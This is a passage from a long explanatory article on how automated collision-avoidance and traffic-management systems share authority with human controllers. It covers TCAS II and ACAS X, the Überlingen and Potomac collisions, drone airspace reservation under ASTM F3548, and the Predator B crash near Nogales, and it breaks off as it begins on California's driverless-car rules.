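Airliners normally fly where an air traffic controller on the ground has cleared them to fly, but equipment on board can override the controller for less than a minute at a time. If the equipment calculates that another aircraft is about to come dangerously close, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. The pilots must follow it even if the controller has just told them to do the opposite.

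The version in general use is TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. International rules require this kind of equipment on turbine-engined aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kg or may carry more than 19 passengers. At least 25,000 aircraft have TCAS II, according to the *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation.

TCAS II works independently of ground equipment and has no information about controllers' plans. It sends radio queries to other aircraft's transponders, which reply with the aircraft's altitude, so it can't detect an aircraft whose transponder is off. In 2006, a business jet with an inactive transponder collided with a Boeing 737 over Brazil, although both aircraft had TCAS II. All 154 people on the airliner were killed.

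### Estimating the time to closest approach

TCAS II bases its warnings on time, because a warning at a fixed distance would give pilots much less time against a fast jet than against a slow light aircraft. In the simplest case, this time is the distance between the aircraft divided by their closing speed. Two airliners meeting head-on at 450 knots each close at a quarter of a nautical mile per second, so at 10 nautical miles they have 40 seconds left.

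Simple division gives too little protection when one aircraft slowly overtakes another. At a closing speed of 60 knots, 35 seconds corresponds to only 0.6 nautical miles, and a slight turn could bring the aircraft together much sooner. TCAS II allows for this by reducing the distance before it divides:

modified time = (r − D²/r) / v

where r is the distance, v the closing speed and D a safety distance that depends on altitude. At typical cruising altitudes, D is 1.1 nautical miles and the limit for a resolution advisory is 35 seconds. The overtaking aircraft then reaches the limit at about 1.4 nautical miles, and the head-on airliners reach it at about 8.9.

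A second test covers altitude. The aircraft must already be within 600 to 800 feet of each other vertically, or be on course to reach the same altitude within a set time. TCAS II issues a resolution advisory only when both tests succeed in the same one-second cycle. The time limits are shorter at lower altitudes:

| Own altitude | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 ft above ground | 20 s | None |
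| 1,000 to 2,350 ft above ground | 25 s | 15 s |
| 2,350 ft above ground to 5,000 ft | 30 s | 20 s |
| 5,000 to 10,000 ft | 40 s | 25 s |
| 10,000 to 20,000 ft | 45 s | 30 s |
| Above 20,000 ft | 48 s | 35 s |

A traffic advisory, announced as "traffic, traffic", prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft and prepare. They may not manoeuvre based on the advisory alone, partly because the cockpit display can be off by up to 30 degrees in showing the other aircraft's direction.

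TCAS II assumes that the aircraft are on a collision course, and it has no data on whether a climbing aircraft is about to level off. Many advisories are therefore unnecessary. When the advisory came, the aircraft in more than two-thirds of European cases still had the separation that controllers must maintain. Pilots have no reliable way to tell at the time which advisories they could safely ignore.

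### Agreeing on opposite manoeuvres

TCAS II first calculates the vertical distance at which the aircraft would pass if its own aircraft climbed or descended at 1,500 feet per minute, and normally picks the direction that gives more distance. It then selects the mildest instruction that achieves an adequate vertical distance, which is 300 to 700 feet depending on altitude.

The calculation assumes that the pilot reacts within 5 seconds and accelerates at a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. With 35 seconds' notice, an aircraft in level flight would then gain about 710 feet by the closest approach. If the pilot took 15 seconds to react, it would gain only about 460 feet, less than the 600 feet that TCAS II aims for at most cruising altitudes.

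If both aircraft have the system, their manoeuvres must not cancel each other out. If the first to identify a threat chooses to climb, it transmits the restriction "do not pass above" to the other aircraft, whose system must then choose a downward advisory. Occasionally both choose the same direction simultaneously. The aircraft whose transponder has the lower permanent address then keeps its choice, and the other reverses. EUROCONTROL points out that calling this "coordination" is misleading, because each aircraft only transmits its intended manoeuvre.

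The crew hears an instruction such as "climb, climb" and sees which vertical speeds to avoid. TCAS II never instructs pilots to turn, because it measures direction too inaccurately. It recalculates every second and can strengthen, weaken or reverse an advisory. Pilots have only 2.5 seconds to start responding to such a change. Warnings about a stall, wind shear or the ground take precedence over TCAS II advisories.

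### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

Late in the evening of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo jet and a Tupolev 154 passenger jet approached each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Zurich air traffic control was handling both. Only one controller was working because a colleague had gone to rest, a practice management had tolerated for years. The controller noticed the conflict too late to maintain the required separation.

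*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation agency BFU, reconstructs the last 50 seconds from the flight recorders and radio recordings. Its times are in UTC, two hours behind local time.

| Time | Boeing, 2 people on board | Tupolev, 69 people on board |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 21:34:49 | | Controller begins an instruction to descend |
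| 21:34:56 | TCAS: "descend, descend" | TCAS: "climb, climb", as the pilot pushes the nose down |
| 21:34:58 | Pilot begins to descend | |
| 21:35:03 | | Controller repeats the instruction, and the crew acknowledges it |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS: "increase descent" | |
| 21:35:19 | Crew reports "TCAS descent" to Zurich | |
| 21:35:24 | | TCAS: "increase climb" |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

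All 71 people died. The two systems had chosen opposite directions, as designed, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller.

The crew had noticed the contradiction. Three seconds after the advisory, a pilot sitting behind the others, who had no official role on the flight, pointed out that TCAS was commanding a climb. The instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot at the controls pulled back and the descent stopped steepening, but he pushed forward again after the controller repeated the instruction. The controller also told them the other aircraft was on their right, when it was on their left.

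The BFU named two immediate causes: the controller's late reaction and the Tupolev crew's decision to keep descending against the TCAS advisory. It also blamed the night staffing and the poor integration of TCAS into aviation as a whole.

The controller repeated the instruction without knowing about either advisory. The Boeing's crew first reported its advisory 23 seconds after receiving it, 13 seconds before the collision. Quicker reporting might have helped, but both crews had little time to talk.

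A similar conflict had occurred in Japan 17 months earlier. The crew of a Boeing 747 followed a controller's instruction to descend while their TCAS was commanding a climb, and the other aircraft also descended, following its own TCAS command. Both crews saw the danger and swerved in time, but the abrupt manoeuvres injured 100 people.

The accidents also exposed a weakness in the software. Both aircraft at Überlingen used version 7.0, which could reverse an advisory that wasn't working, but not if the aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically while moving in the same direction. Version 7.1 checks whether its own aircraft is complying. If one crew disobeys, the system can reverse the advisory for the crew that obeyed, provided at least 10 seconds have passed since the first advisory and at least 4 remain. At Überlingen, these conditions would have allowed a reversal during a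 22-second window. International standards have required this check on all such equipment since 2017.

### The rules before and after

The BFU found that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) rules on TCAS, and the national rules and manuals based on them, were incomplete, inconsistent and partly contradictory. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that regulators and manufacturers had interpreted the ICAO procedures differently. Two crews in the same airspace could therefore have different understandings of whether the controller or the advisory took priority.

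Under current ICAO rules, pilots must follow a resolution advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory, and they must report any departure from the controller's instructions as soon as their workload allows.

Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not attempt to change the aircraft's flight path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict". EUROCONTROL advises controllers to answer "Roger" and to give information about other traffic if the crew asks. When the aircraft leaves its clearance in order to follow the advisory, the controller stops being responsible for keeping it apart from other aircraft affected by the manoeuvre. This may happen several seconds before the controller finds out.

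The ban on intervening would not have stopped the second instruction at Überlingen, because nobody had yet reported an advisory. The pilots' duty to disregard a conflicting instruction is therefore the more important protection. Some countries now display advisories on controllers' screens automatically, but the information can arrive several seconds late, and ICAO has no procedures for using it. If two aircraft are very close and no crew has reported an advisory, EUROCONTROL recommends that controllers tell the pilots to turn, because a turn does not contradict a command to climb or descend.

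Authority passes to the advisory without the controller's consent, much as a ship's emergency override takes control from another station. Both the pilots and the controller must act to restore normal control. After TCAS announces "clear of conflict", the pilots return to their clearance and tell the controller. The controller becomes responsible for separation again after acknowledging that the aircraft is back on its clearance, or after issuing a new clearance that the crew acknowledges. In the European data, the average advisory lasted 25 seconds.

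An advisory can also disappear without that announcement, for example if TCAS loses track of the other aircraft. The danger may remain, so pilots should keep looking out and ask the controller for advice.

The rules still let the captain use "best judgement and full authority" to avoid a collision. This is hard to reconcile with a ban on manoeuvring opposite to a TCAS command, and is best read as covering dangers that TCAS can't assess. According to guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, a crew that does not respond to a command "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation".

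### How often pilots comply

EUROCONTROL's *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (2022) used radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace over 12 months in the late 2010s. Aircraft transmit their advisories to ground radar, so the analysts could compare each one with what the aircraft did next. The recordings covered just over 9 million flight hours and contained 1,242 first advisories, about one for every 7,250 hours. The compliance analysis left out advisories that lasted less than 8 seconds or required no change.

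Pilots were correctly following 55% of the advisories after 8 seconds and 54% after 12 seconds. The other responses were too weak, excessive or in the wrong direction. These figures come from the scoring method that allows for the time an aircraft needs to change from descending to climbing.

*TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a notice from the international federations of pilots and controllers (IFALPA and IFATCA), reports much worse figures from the same study, with pilots following 38% of commands correctly and flying in the opposite direction in 34% of cases. EUROCONTROL used two scoring methods, which may explain the difference. An earlier set of slides, *TCAS pilot compliance assessment* (2020), reports that compliance with commands to climb or descend never exceeded 30%.

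Radar is less precise than an aircraft's own recorder, and a weak response in the right direction counts as a failure. But even by the most favourable figure, pilots did not follow nearly half of the advisories correctly. This rarely leads to a near-collision, because so many advisories are unnecessary. The aircraft passed within 400 feet vertically and 0.4 nautical miles horizontally of each other in only 1.1% of cases.

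Advisories are also rare enough to surprise pilots. Airline data show about one advisory per 3,000 short- and medium-haul flights, so a pilot who makes 500 such flights a year would get one about every six years. Some pilots misread the instruction, give priority to the controller or trust their own sight of another aircraft, which may not be the one that triggered the advisory. Clearer wording can help. An older command, "adjust vertical speed, adjust", always meant that pilots should climb or descend more slowly, but some did the opposite. Version 7.1 replaced it with "level off, level off".

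A crew that disobeys its command also affects the other aircraft, whose system has limited its own choices to fit that command. EUROCONTROL warns that disobeying can be more dangerous than having no TCAS on the disobeying aircraft. According to the ICAO manual it quotes, a crew that doesn't intend to respond leaves other aircraft more freedom by switching to traffic advisories only.

### Advisories that the autopilot carries out

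On many Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can fly the manoeuvre. All A350s and A380s have this function, as do A330s built since April 2012 and A320-family aircraft built since February 2017. By September 2021, it was active on about a third of A330s and A320-family aircraft.

If the autopilot is on when an advisory arrives, the pilots can leave it on and check that the aircraft reaches the required vertical speed. The response begins within 3 to 5 seconds, depending on how sharply the aircraft accelerates. After the advisory ends, the autopilot returns to the selected altitude. The crew must still report to the controller, and can disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand.

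At Überlingen, an advisory took effect only if a pilot acted on it. With automatic execution, the autopilot flies the manoeuvre unless a pilot intervenes, which should prevent many slow, weak and mistaken responses. But a pilot who trusts the controller more than the advisory can still switch the autopilot off, so the conflict between the two sources of authority remains.

Having the aircraft follow advisories automatically adds little risk from false ones, as long as the crew can still respond to a stall or ground warning. In rare cases, TCAS II has treated its own aircraft's transponder as an intruder. An automated aircraft would follow the resulting false advisory, but pilots can't recognise one in time either, and EUROCONTROL expects them to follow it.

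A related Airbus function acts earlier. After a traffic advisory, it makes the aircraft approach its selected altitude more slowly, so that no resolution advisory becomes necessary. If the controller has ordered a particular vertical speed, the crew may need to stop the function from reducing it.

### ACAS X: a table computed in advance

Engineers wrote TCAS II's thresholds and rules by hand. ACAS X, a newer family of systems that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has funded since 2009, chooses advisories from a table that computers calculated during its design. ACAS Xa is the version for airliners.

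The designers started with a statistical model of how aircraft move. They assigned penalties to undesirable outcomes, with a high penalty for a near-collision and lower ones for unnecessary or reversed advisories. Dynamic programming, an optimisation method that works backwards from later decisions to earlier ones, then produced a table with a penalty for each possible action in each situation. The table defines a situation by the time to closest approach, the difference in altitude, both aircraft's vertical speeds and the current advisory.

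In flight, ACAS Xa estimates the probabilities of different positions and speeds, because its measurements contain errors. Put simply, it then calculates for each action:

expected cost = sum of (probability of each situation × table cost in that situation) + extra costs

The extra penalties account for things such as height above the ground and coordination with the other aircraft. ACAS Xa selects the action with the lowest total penalty, which may be to issue no advisory.

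Suppose another aircraft is either levelling off safely above this one or still descending towards it. With invented numbers, issuing no advisory carries a penalty of 0 if the other aircraft is levelling off and 100 if it is still descending, while a "level off" advisory carries penalties of 3 and 10. If the chance that it is still descending is 20%, the expected penalty is 20 for no advisory and 4.4 for "level off", so the system issues the advisory. If the chance is only 2%, the expected penalties are 2 and about 3.1, so the system issues no advisory.

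ACAS X should give fewer unnecessary advisories without reducing safety, but its advisories are harder to explain. An investigator can trace a TCAS II advisory to a threshold, whereas an ACAS X advisory depends on millions of calculations and on the designers' judgement of how bad a false alarm is compared with a collision. But the ACAS X table doesn't change in flight and always gives the same result for the same inputs, so engineers can test it on large numbers of simulated encounters.

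ACAS Xa can coordinate with TCAS II, and pilots must respond to both in the same way. ACAS Xa became an approved alternative in European airspace in March 2025, but a month later EUROCONTROL could not say when the first aircraft would use it there.

### Washington, 29 January 2025

At 8:48 pm on 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) reports 67 deaths, including all 64 people on the jet.

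AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* explains that the jet's TCAS worked as designed and issued no resolution advisory because the jet, which was approaching the runway, was below the altitude limit for one. The helicopter had no integrated system for traffic alerts.

The other protections also failed. The helicopter's crew believed they had the jet in sight, were flying above the permitted altitude for their route, and missed part of an instruction to pass behind the jet because another transmission blocked it. The controller never warned the jet's crew about the helicopter, according to the NTSB (2026) presentation on human performance, and the jet's crew couldn't hear the helicopter's messages because it was on a different frequency. FAA guidance also prohibited them from manoeuvring on a traffic advisory alone.

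The NTSB's probable cause focused on the airspace. According to AVweb, the FAA had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach without procedures to keep the traffic apart, and several organisations had failed to deal with known risks. TCAS is a last resort, and at this height it could not make up for those failures.

#### Reasons for the altitude limit

TCAS II withdraws its commands in stages as an aircraft approaches the ground. "Increase descent" stops at about 1,550 feet above ground, "descend" at 1,100 and all other resolution advisories at 1,000. Each limit is 100 feet lower for a descending aircraft, to prevent rapid switching on and off, so a landing jet loses its last resolution advisories at about 900 feet. The spoken traffic advisory stops below about 500 feet.

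The clearest reason for stopping commands at low altitude is the risk of hitting the ground. From 900 feet, an aircraft descending at 1,500 feet per minute would reach it in 36 seconds. "Climb" commands stop too, although pilots can abandon a landing and climb away. One problem is that some aircraft can't climb fast enough in their landing configuration to obey TCAS II. Another is that aircraft often fly close together on purpose near airports, so advisories there could disrupt many safe landings. EUROCONTROL also warns that crews may start to ignore a system that issues too many unnecessary alerts.

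#### Changes proposed since

NTSB's *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026) reports a simulation in which the helicopter carried ACAS Xr, a version for rotorcraft still in development. The risk of a near-collision fell by more than half, with no change to the altitude limits on the jet. The investigators proposed recommendations on ACAS Xr to the FAA and to RTCA, the US body that writes the technical standards.

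One proposed recommendation called for more detailed spoken traffic alerts, such as "Traffic, two o'clock, high, two miles, descending". FLYING's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision* reports that equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast is at the top of the final list. Both measures would help pilots find other traffic sooner, but neither would give them a command to follow.

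AVweb reports that investigators thought ACAS Xa could also have significantly reduced the risk. But as currently specified, ACAS Xa has the same low-altitude limits as TCAS II, so installing it on airliners would not by itself provide resolution advisories in the last 900 feet of descent. Equipping helicopters with ACAS Xr looks like the more promising first step, because it adds protection without sending commands to an airliner that is about to land. Regulators would still have to find out how often ACAS Xr issues unnecessary commands on routes where helicopters regularly pass close to landing aircraft.

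## Drones: reserved airspace, lost links and changes of control station

Air traffic controllers generally don't keep small, low-flying drones apart from one another, and TCAS can't either, because these drones seldom carry the transponders it depends on. Before each flight, their operators can instead reserve a block of airspace for a stated period. The main technical standard for this, from the international standards organisation ASTM, is the *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (2021), usually called F3548. A UAS, or unmanned aircraft system, is a drone together with its control station and radio links.

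Under the standard, each operator works through a service supplier, a software system that files the operator's flight plans and exchanges data with other suppliers. The suppliers compare plans among themselves under priority rules that the regulator sets, and no central controller assigns the airspace.

### Reserving a four-dimensional volume

A flight plan consists of one or more four-dimensional volumes, each with limits in latitude, longitude and altitude, plus a start and an end time. A drone surveying a field may need only one volume for the whole flight. A delivery drone usually has a chain of overlapping volumes along its route, each reserved only for the time when the drone might be inside it.

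The volumes have to allow for error, because a drone's estimate of its position is slightly wrong, it doesn't follow its path exactly, and wind or a late departure can change its timing. Suppose a drone flying at 15 metres per second crosses a volume 600 metres long. The crossing takes 40 seconds, but if the drone may arrive up to 20 seconds early or late, the operator has to reserve the volume for 80 seconds. Larger margins make it easier to stay inside the plan but leave less room for other operators.

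Two plans conflict if a volume from one shares at least one point with a volume from the other and their times overlap. The regulator decides whether plans of equal priority may conflict. It might allow this for hobby pilots who can see each other's drones. Where it doesn't allow conflicts, the plan filed first takes precedence. ASTM sets no requirements for fair access, so an operator that files early could hold a popular route. Suppliers must, however, log data that may inform later rules.

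A lower-priority flight must plan around a higher-priority one. The FAA's *Operator Consortium Discussion* lists operations that need priority, including emergencies, military flights, air ambulances, law enforcement, and search and rescue. US operators that share airspace have a simpler scheme with two levels, described in Lamprecht's *SDD v2.0 PRD*, a draft product document for the drone company DroneUp. DroneUp had to support the scheme by 6 March 2026. An operator must justify its use of high priority to a committee, and its high-priority plans are then allowed to conflict with low-priority ones, even those of drones already in the air.

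### The version check

Two suppliers could each look at the same airspace, find it free and file overlapping plans. A shared discovery service prevents this. It stores the approximate location of every plan and the contact details of the supplier that manages it, but not the exact volumes. Filing a plan takes five steps:

1. The supplier asks the discovery service which plans lie in or near the airspace it wants.
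2. It requests the details of those plans from the suppliers that manage them. Each plan has a version number, which changes whenever the plan does.
3. It compares the plans with its own and adjusts its own if necessary.
4. It submits its plan to the discovery service, together with the version numbers of all the plans nearby.
5. The discovery service checks these numbers against the current ones. If any is missing or out of date, it rejects the submission and lists the plans concerned. Otherwise it accepts the plan and gives it a version number of its own.

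A complete list of numbers proves that the supplier has obtained the current plans, but not that it compared them correctly. The discovery service doesn't have the exact volumes, so it can't check the comparison, and the system depends on every supplier's software to do it correctly. The FAA's *USS NTAP Service Evaluation Matrix Template* requires suppliers that offer conflict detection to submit a report from an accepted test system.

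Unlike fencing numbers, which protect against an outdated holder, these version numbers protect against outdated information. They also don't increase in sequence, so comparing two of them shows only whether they match.

### Two requests at the same moment

Suppose operators A and B both want to fly along the same street. A plans to be there from 10:05:00 to 10:07:00, between 60 and 90 metres above the ground. B plans to be there from 10:06:00 to 10:08:00, between 70 and 100 metres. The plans overlap for one minute, between 70 and 90 metres. A third plan, C, is already on file for nearby airspace, with version number c1.

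| Time | A's supplier | B's supplier |
|---|---|---|
| 09:58:00 | Finds plan C and obtains c1 | Finds plan C and obtains c1 |
| 09:58:02 | Submits plan A with c1 | Submits plan B with c1 |
| Result | Accepted, with version number a1 | Rejected, because a1 is missing |
| 09:58:03 | | Obtains plan A, finds the overlap and delays B by 90 seconds |
| 09:58:04 | | Submits the new plan with c1 and a1, and the discovery service accepts it |

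The discovery service runs as several synchronised copies, and A and B may use different ones. The copies still have to put the two submissions in order, so the second always fails the check. A few milliseconds of network delay may decide which operator gets the earlier slot.

The discovery service locates plans on a coarse map. It never misses an overlap, but it sometimes reports plans that are close but do not overlap. If A and B had been on neighbouring streets, B's supplier would still have needed a1, but it could then have resubmitted its plan unchanged.

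If B were a high-priority flight carrying blood to an accident, B's supplier would also need a1. Under the two-level scheme, the supplier could then file B's plan despite the overlap. A's supplier would receive a notice, and A would have to change its plan.

### From accepted to contingent

A plan is always in one of five states.

| State | Meaning | Volumes |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | The plan is on file and has no prohibited conflicts | As filed |
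| Activated | The operator has begun to use the plan | As filed |
| Nonconforming | The drone is outside its volumes, or its position reports have stopped for too long | The supplier adds volumes where the drone may go |
| Contingent | The drone can no longer follow the plan | The supplier replaces the original volumes with ones where the drone may go |
| Ended | The operator no longer needs the airspace | The supplier deletes the plan |

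Acceptance doesn't guarantee that the flight can start. To activate a plan, the supplier must again submit the current version numbers of nearby plans. If a priority flight has taken part of the airspace in the meantime, the operator may have to replan first.

A drone that strays can return to the activated state once it is back inside a plan without prohibited conflicts. If it stays outside too long, its plan becomes contingent and can then only end, even if the operator regains control a minute later.

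Suppliers don't need version numbers to mark a plan nonconforming or contingent, because they are reporting where a drone may go and can't wait for the airspace to be free. An operator could use this exception to avoid the check if it could file a new plan as nonconforming from the start. InterUSS, a project that publishes open-source software for the discovery service, tests for this. In its published results, the service correctly refused to create plans directly in either state.

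### Withdrawing permission in flight

Each volume of reserved airspace has an end time, but the standard has no mechanism to make the drone leave. If the drone is still there a minute after that time, it becomes nonconforming and nearby operators' suppliers receive a warning.

If a fire breaks out and the authorities need the airspace sooner, an authorised body can create a constraint, which closes a volume of airspace to some or all flights for a stated period. Suppliers with plans in the area receive a notice and forward it to their operators. The supplier's duty ends there, and the operator is responsible for complying.

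The order therefore passes from the authority to its supplier, then to the operator's supplier, the operator and, by radio, the drone. The standard doesn't prescribe the form of the notice to the operator, which can be a message to the operator's flight software, a text message or an email. At 15 metres per second, a drone travels 900 metres in the minute it might take somebody to read an email, so direct messages between programs are much better where a closure may be urgent.

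A train under ETCS brakes automatically to stay within a shortened movement authority, but F3548 requires no similar enforcement by drones. It also leaves last-minute avoidance between drones to other systems, and doesn't cover drones outside the scheme or most crewed aircraft. ASTM estimates that reserving airspace makes mid-air collisions roughly 100 to 1,000 times less likely, depending mainly on how many operators take part and how often drones depart from their plans.

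A supplier's access to the system is also temporary, because the digital token it uses to identify itself lasts an hour at most. If the authorities refuse to renew the token, the supplier can no longer file plans, but drones already in the air keep flying.

### When the radio link fails

A drone that has lost its radio link can't receive a closure notice or any other new instruction. It can only do what its operator programmed before the link failed, such as landing at once, flying home or circling until contact returns.

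On the ground, the supplier stops receiving position reports. The standard allows short gaps, but after a set time the plan becomes nonconforming, even if the drone is still on its route. Some flights routinely lose contact, such as inspections inside a steel transmission tower or a tunnel. With the regulator's approval, somebody at the site can confirm by eye that the drone is where it should be.

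Other operators need to know where the silent drone will go. If it has a programmed route to a landing site, its supplier can mark a narrow corridor along that route. If the operator has lost control altogether, the supplier may have to mark everywhere the drone could reach. Ignoring wind, that is a circle with an area of

area = π(v·t)²

where v is the drone's speed and t its remaining flying time. With 10 minutes of battery left at 15 metres per second, the drone could be anywhere within 9 km, an area of about 254 square kilometres. If it reliably lands within a minute of losing the link, the radius is 900 metres and the area about 2.5 square kilometres. An operator that programs a quick landing, and can show that it works, therefore leaves other operators far more room. Landing at once is a poor choice over a motorway, however, so the best response may change during the flight.

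Other drones have to avoid a drone that has lost its link, even if their plans came first. Railways similarly block the track around a train that has stopped communicating. If an area on the drone's programmed route is closed after the link fails, the drone will still fly into it. The operator has to check that route before take-off as carefully as the outbound one.

### The Predator B crash near Nogales, 2006

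On 25 April 2006, a Predator B drone on a night patrol of the US border crashed within 100 yards of a house near Nogales, Arizona. The drone had a wingspan of 66 feet (20 metres) and a maximum weight of 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes). Nobody on the ground was hurt. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), addressed to US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), explains how a change of console stopped the drone's engine.

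CBP owned the aircraft, and the manufacturer, General Atomics, supplied the pilot. The control station was at an army airfield and had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot flew from the first while a Border Patrol agent operated the camera from the second. If the first console failed, the pilot could transfer control to the second. One lever had a different function on each console:

| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the camera console |
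|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Closes the iris |

The camera operator normally left the lever in the middle, so the checklist for a frozen console required the pilot to move it forward before transferring control.

#### From the frozen console to the crash

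During the flight, the first console froze. The pilot telephoned an instructor in a building across the airfield, then transferred control to the second console without using the checklist. The lever on the second console was still in the middle. As soon as that console took control, the fuel valve closed and the engine stopped.

The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but didn't know why. The main display on the second console wasn't showing engine data, because the camera operator didn't need it. Another screen normally showed engine warnings, but it listed them among many others in no order of urgency, and the system used the same tone for every fault.

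Without the engine, the aircraft ran on its battery and shut down some equipment to save power, including its satellite link and transponder. The pilot couldn't tell whether the second console had frozen too, and started the procedure that sent the aircraft onto its lost-link route. The aircraft began to follow the route but kept descending until it was too low for a direct radio link with the control station, and further attempts to restore contact failed.

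Recorded data later showed that the second console had been working. The NTSB concluded that a pilot who quickly recognised the engine failure should have been able to restart the engine.

The aircraft also descended below its reserved airspace, which ran from 14,000 to 16,000 feet. Controllers couldn't see its altitude without the transponder. When they contacted the pilot, the pilot didn't tell them it had left this block, and neither side declared an emergency. Aircraft below 14,000 feet therefore had no warning that a drone was gliding down at night.

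#### The lost-link route

The lost-link route was a programmed loop that the aircraft would fly until contact returned or it ran out of fuel and crashed somewhere along the loop. The NTSB found that the planners had no standard safety method for choosing such routes and had given too little thought to people and property below. CBP had also changed some routes without informing air traffic control.

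Pilots didn't fully understand the routes either. One pilot entered a lost-link altitude at take-off but didn't raise it when the aircraft moved to an area that required a higher one. If the link had failed there, the aircraft could have descended out of its reserved airspace even with a working engine.

The route offered little protection at Nogales because it depended on a running engine, and the aircraft could not reopen its fuel valve and restart on its own. The NTSB recommended a restart method that doesn't need a direct radio link, and lost-link routes that can end in a safe area for a crash landing.

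#### Cause

The NTSB listed the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor in the control station. CBP had approved this pilot to fly the Predator B only with an instructor present. The pilot had 519 hours on the earlier Predator A, which has no such lever, and 27 on the Predator B.

The Board also cited repeated, unresolved console freezes. The log listed nine in three months, including two before take-off on the day of the accident. After the last one, staff swapped the main processor boards between the consoles and launched the aircraft. The swap may only have moved the fault to the backup.

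Following the checklist would have prevented the crash, but the design allowed a single forgotten step to stop the engine. In July 2004, a change of operating position had already cut off the fuel to the engine of a very similar aircraft, operated by the US Coast Guard. The engine stopped, but the crew managed to restart it.

### Matching the controls before a handover

If the controls at the new station don't match the machine's current settings, the handover itself acts as a command that the new operator hasn't chosen and may not notice. This kind of mismatch shut off the fuel at Nogales and moved the rudder on the USS John S. McCain.

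The simplest precaution is a checklist, but people are most likely to skip one in an emergency, which is when they need to change consoles. After the crash, designers proposed an interlock that would block a transfer while the levers were in different positions. In 2007, the NTSB couldn't judge whether the interlock worked, because CBP and General Atomics had not released the details.

Such an interlock should compare the second console's settings with the fuel valve position the aircraft reports, because the levers on a frozen first console may no longer show what the aircraft is doing. If that report is also missing, a strict interlock could leave the aircraft with no working console, so the crew would need an override that first shows them which controls don't match.

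In a better design, the aircraft would leave the fuel valve unchanged during a transfer and ignore the new lever's position until somebody deliberately moved the lever. The lever could then point to "closed" while the valve was open, so the console would have to show the valve's real position prominently. Giving the camera its own control would remove the most dangerous mismatch.

Displays need to match too. The pilot moved to a console that had working flight controls but no engine data on its main screen. If the engine warning had appeared there automatically after the transfer, the pilot would have been much more likely to restart the engine in time.

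### Part 108 and U-space in late 2026

Part 108, the FAA's planned rule for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight, was still not final on 8 December 2026, a day after the deadline set by Congress. *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final text had been under White House review since 10 July. A companion rule, Part 146, would govern outside service providers. AUVSI, the drone industry's association, called for both rules to be published immediately and wants operators who now fly under individual waivers to have a clear way to move to the new system.

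The FAA's proposal, published in August 2025, would allow drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg) with their load to fly up to 400 feet above the ground (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025, *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule*).

The most disputed part would require crewed aircraft that don't electronically broadcast their position to give way to drones in some circumstances. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, lists exceptions for aircraft arriving at or leaving airports, for the controlled airspace around busier airports, and for the most densely populated areas. The pilots' association AOPA wants to keep the present right-of-way rules, which are based on manoeuvrability, and to require drones to detect all aircraft, including those that don't broadcast. The FAA reopened the public comment period on these points in January 2026.

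AOPA has the stronger safety argument. A pilot may not be able to spot a small drone in time to give way to it, and F3548 doesn't solve this problem, because it accounts for a crewed flight only if somebody has entered it as a constraint. But equipment that detects every aircraft adds weight and cost, which matters most for the smallest drones.

Europe's equivalent is U-space. The EU's main regulation on it, Implementing Regulation 2021/664, has applied since January 2023. It lets member states designate airspace in which drone operators must use certified traffic services. Providers of these services must keep checking the flights they have authorised against new restrictions and crewed traffic, and change or withdraw an authorisation if necessary. This goes further than F3548, which only requires a supplier to forward the notice of a constraint.

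European guidance names F3548 as a possible way to comply with the U-space rules, according to ASTM's *Revision of F3548-21 Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)*. The revision is meant to close gaps between the standard and the rules, and covers priority, pre-emption, negotiation between operators and fairness.

Test results are easier to find than results from live operation. The FAA's *UFT Final Report* describes a field test of the standard, conducted from July 2022 to April 2023 with software from six companies. The FAA has planned to collect data at its first operational site, partly to validate the safety case for conflict detection. Neither the FAA nor the European authorities appears to have published figures from routine flights on how many operators take part, how often drones leave their reserved volumes, or how long a withdrawal takes to reach an aircraft. Without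 the first two figures, nobody can tell whether ASTM's estimate of a 100- to 1,000-fold reduction in collision risk holds in daily use.

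## Driverless cars: emergency exclusion zones and permit restrictions in California

In California, a firefighter or police dispatcher can close part of a city to driverless cars by sending a message to the companies that run them. The companies must then pass the order on to their vehicles, as with closures of drone airspace. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can also restrict or suspend a whole fleet's permit. In November 2026 it barred driverless cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, from every freeway in the state.

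The current rules date from 28 April 2026, when the California DMV announced their adoption in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The state law behind the exclusion zones took effect on 1 July.

### Layers of permission

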